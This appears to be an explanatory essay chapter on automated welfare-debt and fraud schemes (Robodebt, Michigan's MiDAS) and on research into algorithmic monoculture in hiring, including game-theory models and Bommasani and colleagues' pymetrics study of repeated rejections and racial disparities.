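While the scheme ran, from about July 2015 to November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. Carney, citing the later public inquiry, gives a larger count of 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had matched welfare and tax records before. Automation removed the human investigation that used to follow a match, and by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports.

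People found the error early and repeatedly. Lawyers at the social services department raised concerns in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. Shorten, as minister for government services, told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where citizens can challenge government decisions, had made a series of rulings against the scheme from 2016. The inquiry concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017.

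A tribunal ruling helped only the person who had appealed, though, and the program kept sending the same demand to everyone else. Carney writes that the government gamed the tribunal process to avoid accountability. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from the one that began Robodebt, so the people who could stop the scheme had a reason not to. It ended only when the Federal Court dealt with a test case in November 2019, nearly three years after the problem had, in the inquiry's view, become plain.

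The uniformity of the error helped once the government gave in. Every debt based solely on averaging had the same flaw, so one legal conclusion applied to all of them, and the government could promise to withdraw the debts and refund the money in bulk. It had paid back A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement, which added A$112 million. But the settlement money was shared among some 400,000 people, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that 54% of recipients got less than A$300.

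Documents that the inquiry made public then led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Many of those eligible can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, or ask for an individual assessment of losses such as psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, says fixed payments should arrive between that month and March 2027, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028.

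Those dates show that a single repair for everyone has limits. A computer can reverse 433,000 identical calculations, but the demands affected each person's savings, health or family differently. Somebody has to assess those effects case by case, in some instances more than a decade later.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how it worked. When the program found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire. If they didn't answer within ten days, it treated their silence as fraud and fined them automatically. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted no human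 had double-checked the program's conclusions.

The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) dates the automatic decisions from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015. The agency also ran the program on claims from the previous six years, which harmed more people. Yet replaying old cases is also a way to find the people a faulty rule has harmed.

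Michigan acknowledged that the program was wrong in 93% of the cases that no human reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. When a federal lawsuit ended in early 2017, officials had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and they were still checking. A lawyer in the case expected over 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals.

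An error rate of 93% is easy to detect. If an official had investigated 20 of the unreviewed findings by hand in the first month, 18 or 19 would on average have been false. The program still ran for 23 months. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic decisions in August 2015, the year claimants sued. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made the new practices binding.

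Compensation took far longer than the repair. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for people whose wages and tax refunds the state had seized. The state fought it for seven years before agreeing to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the court's final approval in January 2024, with payments to follow that quarter. The approval came more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic decisions. The roughly 3,000 people in the class were to receive more than the state had wrongly claimed from them, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

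### Who can stop a faulty rule

In both schemes the error was crude and many of its victims complained, yet it took nearly two years to stop one scheme and longer to stop the other. This is evidence against the idea that people correct a repeated error sooner because it is conspicuous. It is a weaker argument for human discretion, since inconsistent officials can also accuse innocent people, and Michigan could at least count its false findings because a single program had produced them.

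The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, made several recommendations meant to ensure that agencies act on errors once they are found. It wanted the government to disclose business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and to consider giving a body power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that officials bring significant tribunal rulings to the department head's attention and that the tribunal publish them, which would make it harder for an agency to keep losing the same argument in private.

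The government accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle, but Carney doubts they would stop another Robodebt. He thinks the reforms have restored ways for individuals to challenge a decision while neglecting errors that affect everyone. Agencies can still keep the workings of an automated scheme secret. Robodebt fell because it was illegal, so the courts may have no grounds to end a future scheme that is lawful but relies on wrong facts or arithmetic.

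Errors in private screening are even harder to correct. People who received a Robodebt notice knew that the government had accused them and knew what they had earned, but a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the rejection was justified. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, points out that rejected applicants rarely have access to the score that disqualified them, let alone the data behind it.

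## Does a rule shared by many firms shut out more people or choose worse ones?

If all ten firms use the same vendor's rule and it wrongly marks the applicant down, she may well end up without a job. Critics of algorithmic monoculture often infer that shared rules increase the number of jobless people, but Hedden and Raghavan object that this number depends on how many jobs there are. If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs and the firms fill all of them, 500 people will not get one, whether or not the firms share a rule.

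A different complaint is that firms choose worse people when they share a rule. Even if they hire the same number of people, the jobs could go to less able applicants.

### The same number of jobs for different people

In the earlier calculation, a shared rule shut out 20% of qualified applicants and independent decisions shut out almost none. But that calculation assumed there were enough jobs for each firm to accept everyone it judged good enough. When the number of jobs is fixed, firms that share a rule hire from the same ranked list. Firm 1 hires the top candidate, and Firm 2 hires the runner-up, whom Firm 1 turned down.

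Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, or one time in three.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's six possible rankings put A first, and three of Firm 2's six put B above C, which makes six pairs. C also misses out if Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which makes another six. C's chance of missing out is therefore 12 in 36, again one in three.

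The two systems can still leave different people without a job. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A, Firm 2 hires C, and B is left without a job despite coming second on both lists. If both firms had used the same list, whichever of the two it was, B would have been hired.

B's case also matters for discrimination, because it shows that people can miss out without coming last on anyone's list. One biased rule can shut out a whole ethnic group if every firm uses it, but separate rules can also shut out a group without all sharing that bias. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that which is riskier depends on what we know about the rules. If every available rule puts some small group at the bottom, a shared rule is sure to exclude one. If no rule does so, a shared rule can't exclude a whole group, but separate rules still might. If we know nothing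 about the rules, the risk is the same for shared and separate rules.

A shared rule might also leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent rule would factor in recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking would change. They add that separate rules may also keep picking the same people, especially if together they measure ability well. Their first point depends on how often the data change, and a new qualification wouldn't alter the game records that pymetrics reuses.

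### When a shared rule does shut out more people

The argument about job numbers fails if the number of successful applicants can vary. Suppose ten banks each issue a credit card to anyone who scores at least 600. If the banks use separate scores, more people will reach 600 at least once and get a card than if the banks share one score. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is closer to hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a bank that finds too few acceptable borrowers can invest its money elsewhere, so the number of loans is less fixed than the number of jobs.

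The argument also assumes that each person takes only one job. Hedden and Raghavan contrast this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. If five juries share a ranking, one actor wins all five prizes, whereas separate rankings could produce five winners. They expect competition to limit this, since few people would watch the later ceremonies if they already knew the result.

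Screening for human review is a harder case. Suppose ten firms with one job each receive the same 100 applications, and each firm's software passes 20 of them to a recruiter. If the firms share software, all ten recruiters see the same 20 applications and no recruiter reads the other 80. If each program instead picked its 20 at random, only about 11 applicants would reach no recruiter, though the firms would still hire ten people.

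Hedden and Raghavan discuss Kathleen Creel's argument that only applicants who reach a human reader have had a chance at the job. They reply that reaching one is usually worth little unless it changes who gets hired, though they concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. Bommasani and colleagues counted rejections at the screening stage in the pymetrics data, so their figures don't show how many people ended up without work.

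Firms may also fail to fill their jobs. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of applicants. Each score is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Suppose ten firms can each interview one person, and the ten best applicants have chances of 90%, 89% and so on down to 81%. If every firm interviews the top applicant, at most one firm makes a hire. If each firm interviews a different person, the firms make 8.55 hires on average.

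Firms have a reason to spread out, because a firm is more likely to hire the second-best applicant if it has no rivals than the best applicant if it has nine. Baek and colleagues show that when there are many firms and few interviews, firms that act on this come close to the largest possible number of hires. But they need to know how many rivals are interviewing the same person, and a firm might need hundreds of past cases to work this out from its own records. The vendor would have to tell them. (The model covers a single round of interviews. In practice, firms that fail to hire can interview more people, so part of the loss would be delay.)

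### How a more accurate rule can lead to worse hires

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how relying on the same information can lower the quality of firms' hires. Half of job seekers are highly productive, and two firms together have jobs for half of all job seekers. Each firm's software reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. It gives highly productive people a score of 1 and everyone else 0, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If both firms read CVs, they make the same errors, and 69% of their hires are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, the figure is 73%.

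The firms hire the same number of people in both cases because they adjust their cutoffs. If they share a source, they have to accept everyone who scores above 0.5 to fill their jobs. If they use separate sources, applicants have two chances at a high score, so the cutoff has to rise to about 1.05. Two chances to pass the higher cutoff separate strong applicants from weak ones better than one chance to pass the lower one.

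In this example the two sources are equally good. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of hires even if it is more accurate than the firms' own recruiters, and that firms may adopt it anyway. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or the algorithm. The recruiters make mistakes independently of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. Each firm then hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

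Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by a constant (2 for the recruiters and about 2.17 for the algorithm). The average values of the firms' hires are then as follows.

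| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its recruiter | 6.21 each | Firm 1 gets 6.14, Firm 2 gets 6.38 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1 gets 6.38, Firm 2 gets 6.14 | 6.18 each |

If both firms start with recruiters and Firm 1 switches to the algorithm, its average rises from 6.21 to 6.38. Firm 2's average falls to 6.14 because Firm 1 now takes the best candidate more often. Firm 2 can raise its average to 6.18 by switching too. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both do worse when they both use it than when they both use recruiters.

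Sharing the algorithm hurts the firm that hires second. If both firms use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 5.00 on average. Its own recruiter would assess the remaining candidates afresh and choose a hire worth 5.15. But a firm that hires first gets 7.36 with the algorithm and 7.14 with its recruiter. Since a firm is equally likely to go first or second, the gain of 0.22 outweighs the loss of 0.15, so the firm adopts the algorithm and has no reason to consider the harm to its rival.

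Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. They prove that it can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first concerns two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about who is best. The top candidate on one of them must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1-\pi_2 \mid \pi_1\neq\sigma_1]>0$$

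Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the first two candidates on one ranking, and $\sigma_1$ is the value of the first candidate on the other. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

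The conditions hold for every Mallows model but not for every kind of error. In the well-known Plackett-Luce ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which has 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate independent one.

The harmful range of accuracy can also be narrow. In the example with three candidates, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm has reason to keep its recruiter, and above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with two firms. In another with three firms, the average value per hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

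### What changes when there are many firms

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study markets with many firms, where applicants also choose between offers. Each applicant has a true value, and each firm sees that value plus an error, which is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm but differs between firms if they evaluate applicants separately. Each firm makes an offer to everyone above a cutoff, set so that the applicants who accept exactly fill its jobs. Each applicant accepts the offer she likes best. This produces a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they have.

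With separate evaluations, an applicant gets a job if her *highest* score clears the cutoff. That score is likely to overstate her true value, but if errors can't be very large, the overstatement is about the same for almost everyone. Suppose errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. A single error has a standard deviation of 0.29. The largest of 25 errors is nearly always close to +0.5, and its standard deviation is only 0.04. Comparing applicants' highest scores is then almost as good as comparing their true values.

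Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms that evaluate applicants separately come ever closer to hiring only the best ones. A shared algorithm makes the same errors however many firms use it. With enough firms, separate evaluations therefore lead to better hires, even if each is much less accurate than the algorithm.

This result holds if very large errors are rare enough, meaning that the error distribution has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as with bell-curve errors. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that long-tailed errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a recruiter occasionally overrates someone enormously, perhaps because they went to the same school. With enough firms, the jobs go to applicants who happened to meet such a recruiter, and in the limit all applicants have the same chance whatever their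 ability. With exponential errors, adding firms changes little. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether separate evaluations help until someone measures how often real firms make huge mistakes in an applicant's favour.

Successful applicants can do better under a shared algorithm. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who clears the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm she applied to and can take her favourite job. With separate evaluations, her only offer may come from her seventh choice. In Ballestero and colleagues' two-firm example, everyone hired through a shared source gets the firm they prefer, compared with about 63% of those hired through separate sources. Hedden and Raghavan add that several offers may help an applicant negotiate higher pay, though they note that most research on this concerns people who already have jobs.

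Some strong applicants are therefore more likely to get a job if firms evaluate them separately, but more likely to get the job they want most if firms share an algorithm. An applicant whose savings are running out may care more about getting any job at all.

Peng and Garg find that sending more applications improves someone's chance of getting a job when firms evaluate applicants separately, but not when they share an algorithm. Separate evaluation is why ten applications protect the applicant in the earlier examples. But when jobs are limited, some of the jobs won this way would otherwise have gone to equally good applicants who can't apply as often. In US college admissions, students who sent at least 15 applications through a common online system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Firms lose too, because it's harder for them to tell ability from persistence.

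### How large is the loss?

These models favor separate evaluations by assuming that their errors are fully independent. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human errors are correlated too. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so an applicant can meet the same bias in all ten interviews. But human prejudice also varies across firms, as noted earlier, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that employers who switched to similar language models would create new patterns of exclusion instead of continuing the old ones.

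Hedden and Raghavan next reply that firms can seek other advice if the shared rule serves them badly. They cite *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that the price of anarchy is at most two, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who wrote the two-firm model with Raghavan.) The price of anarchy is the highest total value of hires that the firms could achieve, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice.

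To see why, take the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. In equilibrium, some of them have already accepted another job before the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If these people account for at least half the total value, the firms already get that half in equilibrium. If they account for less, more than half the value is still available when the firms that would have hired the remaining people get their turns. Each firm could then get its share of that value, on average, by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half the total.

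Hedden and Raghavan take the bound to show that sharing a rule can do only modest harm if firms are free to choose. The bound guarantees that firms keep at least half the attainable value, which isn't very reassuring by itself, though the losses in worked examples are far smaller. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce. Total value can then be positive under the best arrangement and negative in equilibrium, so the ratio of the two no longer makes sense.

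The bound also requires that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to rank the better one higher as to rank the worse one higher. A fixed rule that always ranks a qualified applicant with a career gap below a weaker applicant without one violates this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the bound to milder violations. If a source is up to twice as likely to order a pair wrongly as correctly, the limit rises from two to five. Without any such condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the systematic errors that cause the most concern about shared rules.

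A third reply is that a shared rule can combine the information that separate firms would have used. Such a rule is called an ensemble, and the simplest kind gives each candidate the average of the firms' scores. Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms share one evaluation of each candidate, and under polyculture, each firm makes its own. Under ensemble monoculture, all firms share the average of the evaluations they would have made separately.

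The simulation ran 1,000 times for each number of firms. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and applicants chose between offers. The ensemble hired the best people in every case, polyculture came a close second, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further behind. The ensemble did better than polyculture because it used all the evaluations in every decision, whereas each firm in the polyculture used only its own.

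The simulation favours averaging because its firms are unbiased and their errors are independent. As with the panel of judges earlier, averaging would not remove a bias that the firms shared. It would also be expensive. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a vendor would have to collect both kinds of data for every candidate. To reproduce the judgment of many recruiters, the vendor would have to ask all of them, which would defeat much of the purpose of an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that averaging may be impractical.

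### When nobody tries the rejected option again

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be its failure to explore. Suppose a recruitment platform has placed five graduates from each of two training schemes. By chance, three succeeded from the first scheme and only one from the second, although in the long run 50% of the first scheme's graduates succeed and 70% of the second's do. If the platform uses a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the better record so far, it will keep choosing the first scheme. It will never learn that the second is better unless the first's observed success rate falls below 20%. Lenders face a similar problem, since they don't see whether the borrowers they rejected would have repaid.

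Economists and computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. A player pulls one of several arms and sees only the reward from that arm. Hedden and Raghavan compare one greedy sequence of choices, in which everyone learns from everyone else, with several separate groups that learn only from their own choices. All groups start with the same few observations. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, the single sequence is more likely to leave society unable to tell which arm is best.

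The proof uses the probability, $w$, that a greedy learner with a given starting record permanently settles on the worse arm. In the long run, $k$ separate groups fail to reveal the better arm only if they all settle on the worse one, which has probability $w^k$. If $w$ is 30%, five groups all fail about 0.24% of the time. Using separate groups helps much less if the starting record is very misleading. If $w$ is 95%, all five still fail 77% of the time. Success here means only that someone who could see every group's results would identify the better arm, and any group that has settled on the worse arm will keep choosing it.

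Hiring differs from this model because two firms can't employ the same person at once. Even firms with identical rankings have to hire people further down the list, and the firms learn something about those people. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, in which each firm hires one of 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. Firms begin with five observations of each candidate's performance, which are shared by all firms under monoculture and separate for each firm under polyculture. After every round, all firms see how everyone's hires performed.

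Hedden and Raghavan found that polyculture lost less value than monoculture over the 200 rounds and led to fewer mistakes about which candidates were among the best. This held for every number of firms they tried, whether the hiring order stayed the same or changed each round. But polyculture also started with more information, because ten firms with separate observations have 50 per candidate between them, while ten firms that share the same observations have only five. When they gave every firm the pooled observations, this ensemble lost far less value than polyculture and identified the best candidates about equally well.

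The simulation also assumes that employers learn how their rivals' employees perform, which firms rarely disclose. Without that information, a firm that discovers an undervalued worker may be the only one to benefit, and other firms may go on rejecting similar people.

A shared rule can give extra credit to candidates it has little information about, so that firms try some of them and learn how they do. The firm that tries them takes the risk, while later users get much of the benefit, so firms might prefer a greedy rule, which gives no such credit. Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms such as LinkedIn experiment anyway, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide enough variety for everyone to learn. They also cite Li, Raymond and Bergman, who tested a rule that gives this extra credit on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more demographically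 diverse group than greedy rules did, because there was more uncertainty about candidates from minority backgrounds.

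## Do hiring algorithms reject the same applicants everywhere?

The harm a shared vendor can do depends on how often the firms using it reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues tried to measure this in 2022 with experiments on public datasets, and in 2026 they published an analysis of a vendor's records on millions of real applicants.

In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues test the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems that share parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often. If this is right, ten firms could each have their own hiring model and still all reject the same applicant because the models share parts.

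The researchers first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using US census survey data, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from one shared sample of people or each from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. The researchers then counted how many people all three models got wrong and divided this by the number expected from the models' separate error rates. They ran similar tests on German credit records and a third dataset, with four types of model.

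Sharing the data generally raised this ratio, although at some sample sizes it made no difference or even lowered it. The models' separate error rates were almost identical in both versions, so someone who checked the accuracy of each model in turn wouldn't have noticed the problem. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. The models could therefore keep failing the same person without consistently failing one race. (The test is still some distance from hiring, because the three models predicted different things about each person, whereas ten employers often want to know much the same thing.)

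The researchers next tested shared foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. These results gave the hypothesis less support. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting some from CLIP, an existing image model, and others from scratch. The models trained from scratch shared no foundation model, yet they failed on the same photographs most often. The researchers suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had already learned from a much larger collection.

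Failures also coincided more when developers left the foundation model CLIP unchanged and added a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. But in tests on text, a method that left 99.92% of a language model's parameters unchanged led to about as much overlap in failures as retraining all of them. Two hiring products built on the same foundation model therefore won't necessarily reject the same people, and the only way to find out is to compare their decisions.

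### Four million applications through one vendor

For the 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover almost 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

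An applicant for one of these positions plays 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. Software converts her play into numbers, which the model for that position combines into a score between 0 and 1. The more her play resembles that of the employer's current staff in the role, the higher the score. A score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a lower score as "do not recommend".

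On average, 41.8% of applications fall below the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because the average position attracts 2,404 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at those the software didn't recommend.

To see whether the same people kept failing, the researchers compared the share who got no recommendation at all with the share that independent decisions would produce. They multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results over everyone who had made the same number of applications:

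$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-s_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of applicants, $J_i$ is the set of positions to which applicant $i$ applied, and $s_j$ is the share of applicants recommended for position $j$. Using each position's own rate matters because people who apply only to very selective positions will often be rejected from all of them even if the decisions are independent.

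Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had turned down exactly 41.8% of applicants, independently of the others, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which uses the actual rejection rates, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

However, few people applied often enough to risk many rejections. About 84% of applicants made a single application through pymetrics, and only 522 made exactly ten, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. That is still far more than chance would produce, since if decisions were independent and made at the average rate, fewer than one of the 522 would be rejected all ten times. But people who apply to ten positions through one vendor may not be typical.

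Identical models explain little of the excess, because few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of those who failed everywhere were assessed by separate models that drew on largely the same games.

### Racial disparities that the totals hide

The study also looked at whether the models favoured some racial groups. Under US regulators' rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure attracts scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. The legal term for such a gap is adverse impact.

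When all positions are combined, pymetrics met the four-fifths rule. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 90%. The company's researchers had published similar results. But US guidance applies the rule to each job separately, and combining jobs can hide large differences. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for a warehouse job, and the same numbers for a finance job. It recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants for the warehouse job, but 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for the finance job. Both groups have an overall rate of 55%, yet the vendor recommends Black applicants for the finance job at only two thirds of the White rate.

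Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one at a time and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. They had corrected for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would show adverse impact by chance. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%.

The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have got through. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions with too little data.

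The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may have learned to treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana adds that the models are trained on each firm's current employees, who may not be a diverse group. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

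Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since a test may serve a legitimate business need and have no less discriminatory alternative. The researchers couldn't check whether such an alternative existed.

These disparities also can't explain most of the repeated rejections. If Black applicants had an independent 47.5% chance of rejection at every position, which is their average rate, only about 0.06% of those who applied to ten positions would be rejected from all of them. The observed 4% must come mainly from differences between individuals, as in the 2022 experiments, where the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups.

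### Sending 939 people to 495 models

An applicant who failed at four positions might have succeeded at a fifth. With human recruiters, the only way to find out would be to send more applications. Pymetrics had fixed models and stored game records, so it could find out by running the models again. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked the company to score them with 495 of its models. Results were available for only 939 of the applicants because the company's computer systems had changed.

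Each of the 939 applicants was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11% of them. This is evidence against the idea that pymetrics had in effect blacklisted some people for all its clients.

Nobody applies to 495 positions, though, and many of those jobs would be in the wrong country or line of work. The researchers gave each person a narrower set of plausible options, made up of every model that had scored anyone who applied to any of the same jobs. On average, this expanded a person's options from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many people failed every model drawn for them.

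This replay produced the earlier finding that it took 25 applications instead of 10 to bring the share of applicants rejected everywhere below 0.1%. That figure is an average across applicants, so those whom the models tend to reject are more likely to get no recommendations from 25 applications. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, she would still have about a 6% chance of getting none. She would need about 60 applications to reduce that chance to 0.1%.

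The replay also removes a possible distortion in the original records. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who have made ten applications may include an unusually large share of people who keep getting rejected. In the replay everyone makes the same number of applications, and the excess remains.

### Is the vendor the cause?

An excess of repeated rejections doesn't prove that a shared vendor caused them, since unrelated firms can also find the same applicants weak or hard to judge.

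Suppose 15% of applicants have an 88% chance of rejection at any position and the other 85% have a 34% chance. The overall rejection rate is then 42%, as in the pymetrics data. If every position decides independently, the share who fail at all of their first four is

$$0.15\times 0.88^4 + 0.85\times 0.34^4 \approx 10\%$$

and the share who fail at ten is about 4%. Both match the published rates, although this example has no shared vendor at all. The rates alone therefore can't tell us whether the 15% are poor candidates whom every firm is right to reject, or good ones whom the games misjudge.

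Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. Without such evidence, nobody can say how many of the repeated rejections were mistaken.

The researchers try to answer the objection with the fictitious CVs mentioned earlier, whose pattern of rejections was indistinguishable from what independent decisions would produce. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 of these applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one applicant, even if the home addresses differed. Among 318 such applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back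 from nobody, compared with 33.3% expected if the decisions were independent. Among 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. But the economists had designed their fictitious applicants' CVs to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing, such as race, age and gender. A real applicant with little experience is likely to be rejected by several unrelated firms because they all want experience. The experiment's design removed such differences in merit, which are one of the main causes of correlated rejections, so we can't use its results to estimate how often unrelated employers would reject the same real people.

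The two datasets also cover different jobs, since the fictitious applicants sought only entry-level ones while pymetrics screened for senior ones too. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms, so the experiment doesn't compare algorithms with people. A better test would screen one group of real applicants with models from several unrelated vendors and with several models from the same vendor. If the vendor matters, the results from the same vendor's models should overlap more.

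The company also reuses game records, which could cause repeated rejections even if the models differ. If an applicant was tired or distracted when she played, every model will assess her using that same session until the record expires. Using different models wouldn't fully solve this, but letting her play again might.

The study also covers only the algorithms' recommendations, so it doesn't show who ended up without work. Employers used the scores in different ways, and some saw several grades instead of a yes or no. Where there are fewer applications, recruiters sometimes shortlist people from the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking. Applicants who are recommended may still have little chance of being hired, since the algorithms recommend about 1,400 people for the average position.

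Finally, the data end in 2022 and come from a vendor that assesses applicants with games. Software that reads CVs may reject different people, and language models have other problems. The study is good evidence that rejections within one vendor's system were far from independent, but weaker evidence that the vendor caused this.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit may reveal more about Workday, a much larger vendor that sells recruiting software, including AI tools that assess applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using those tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

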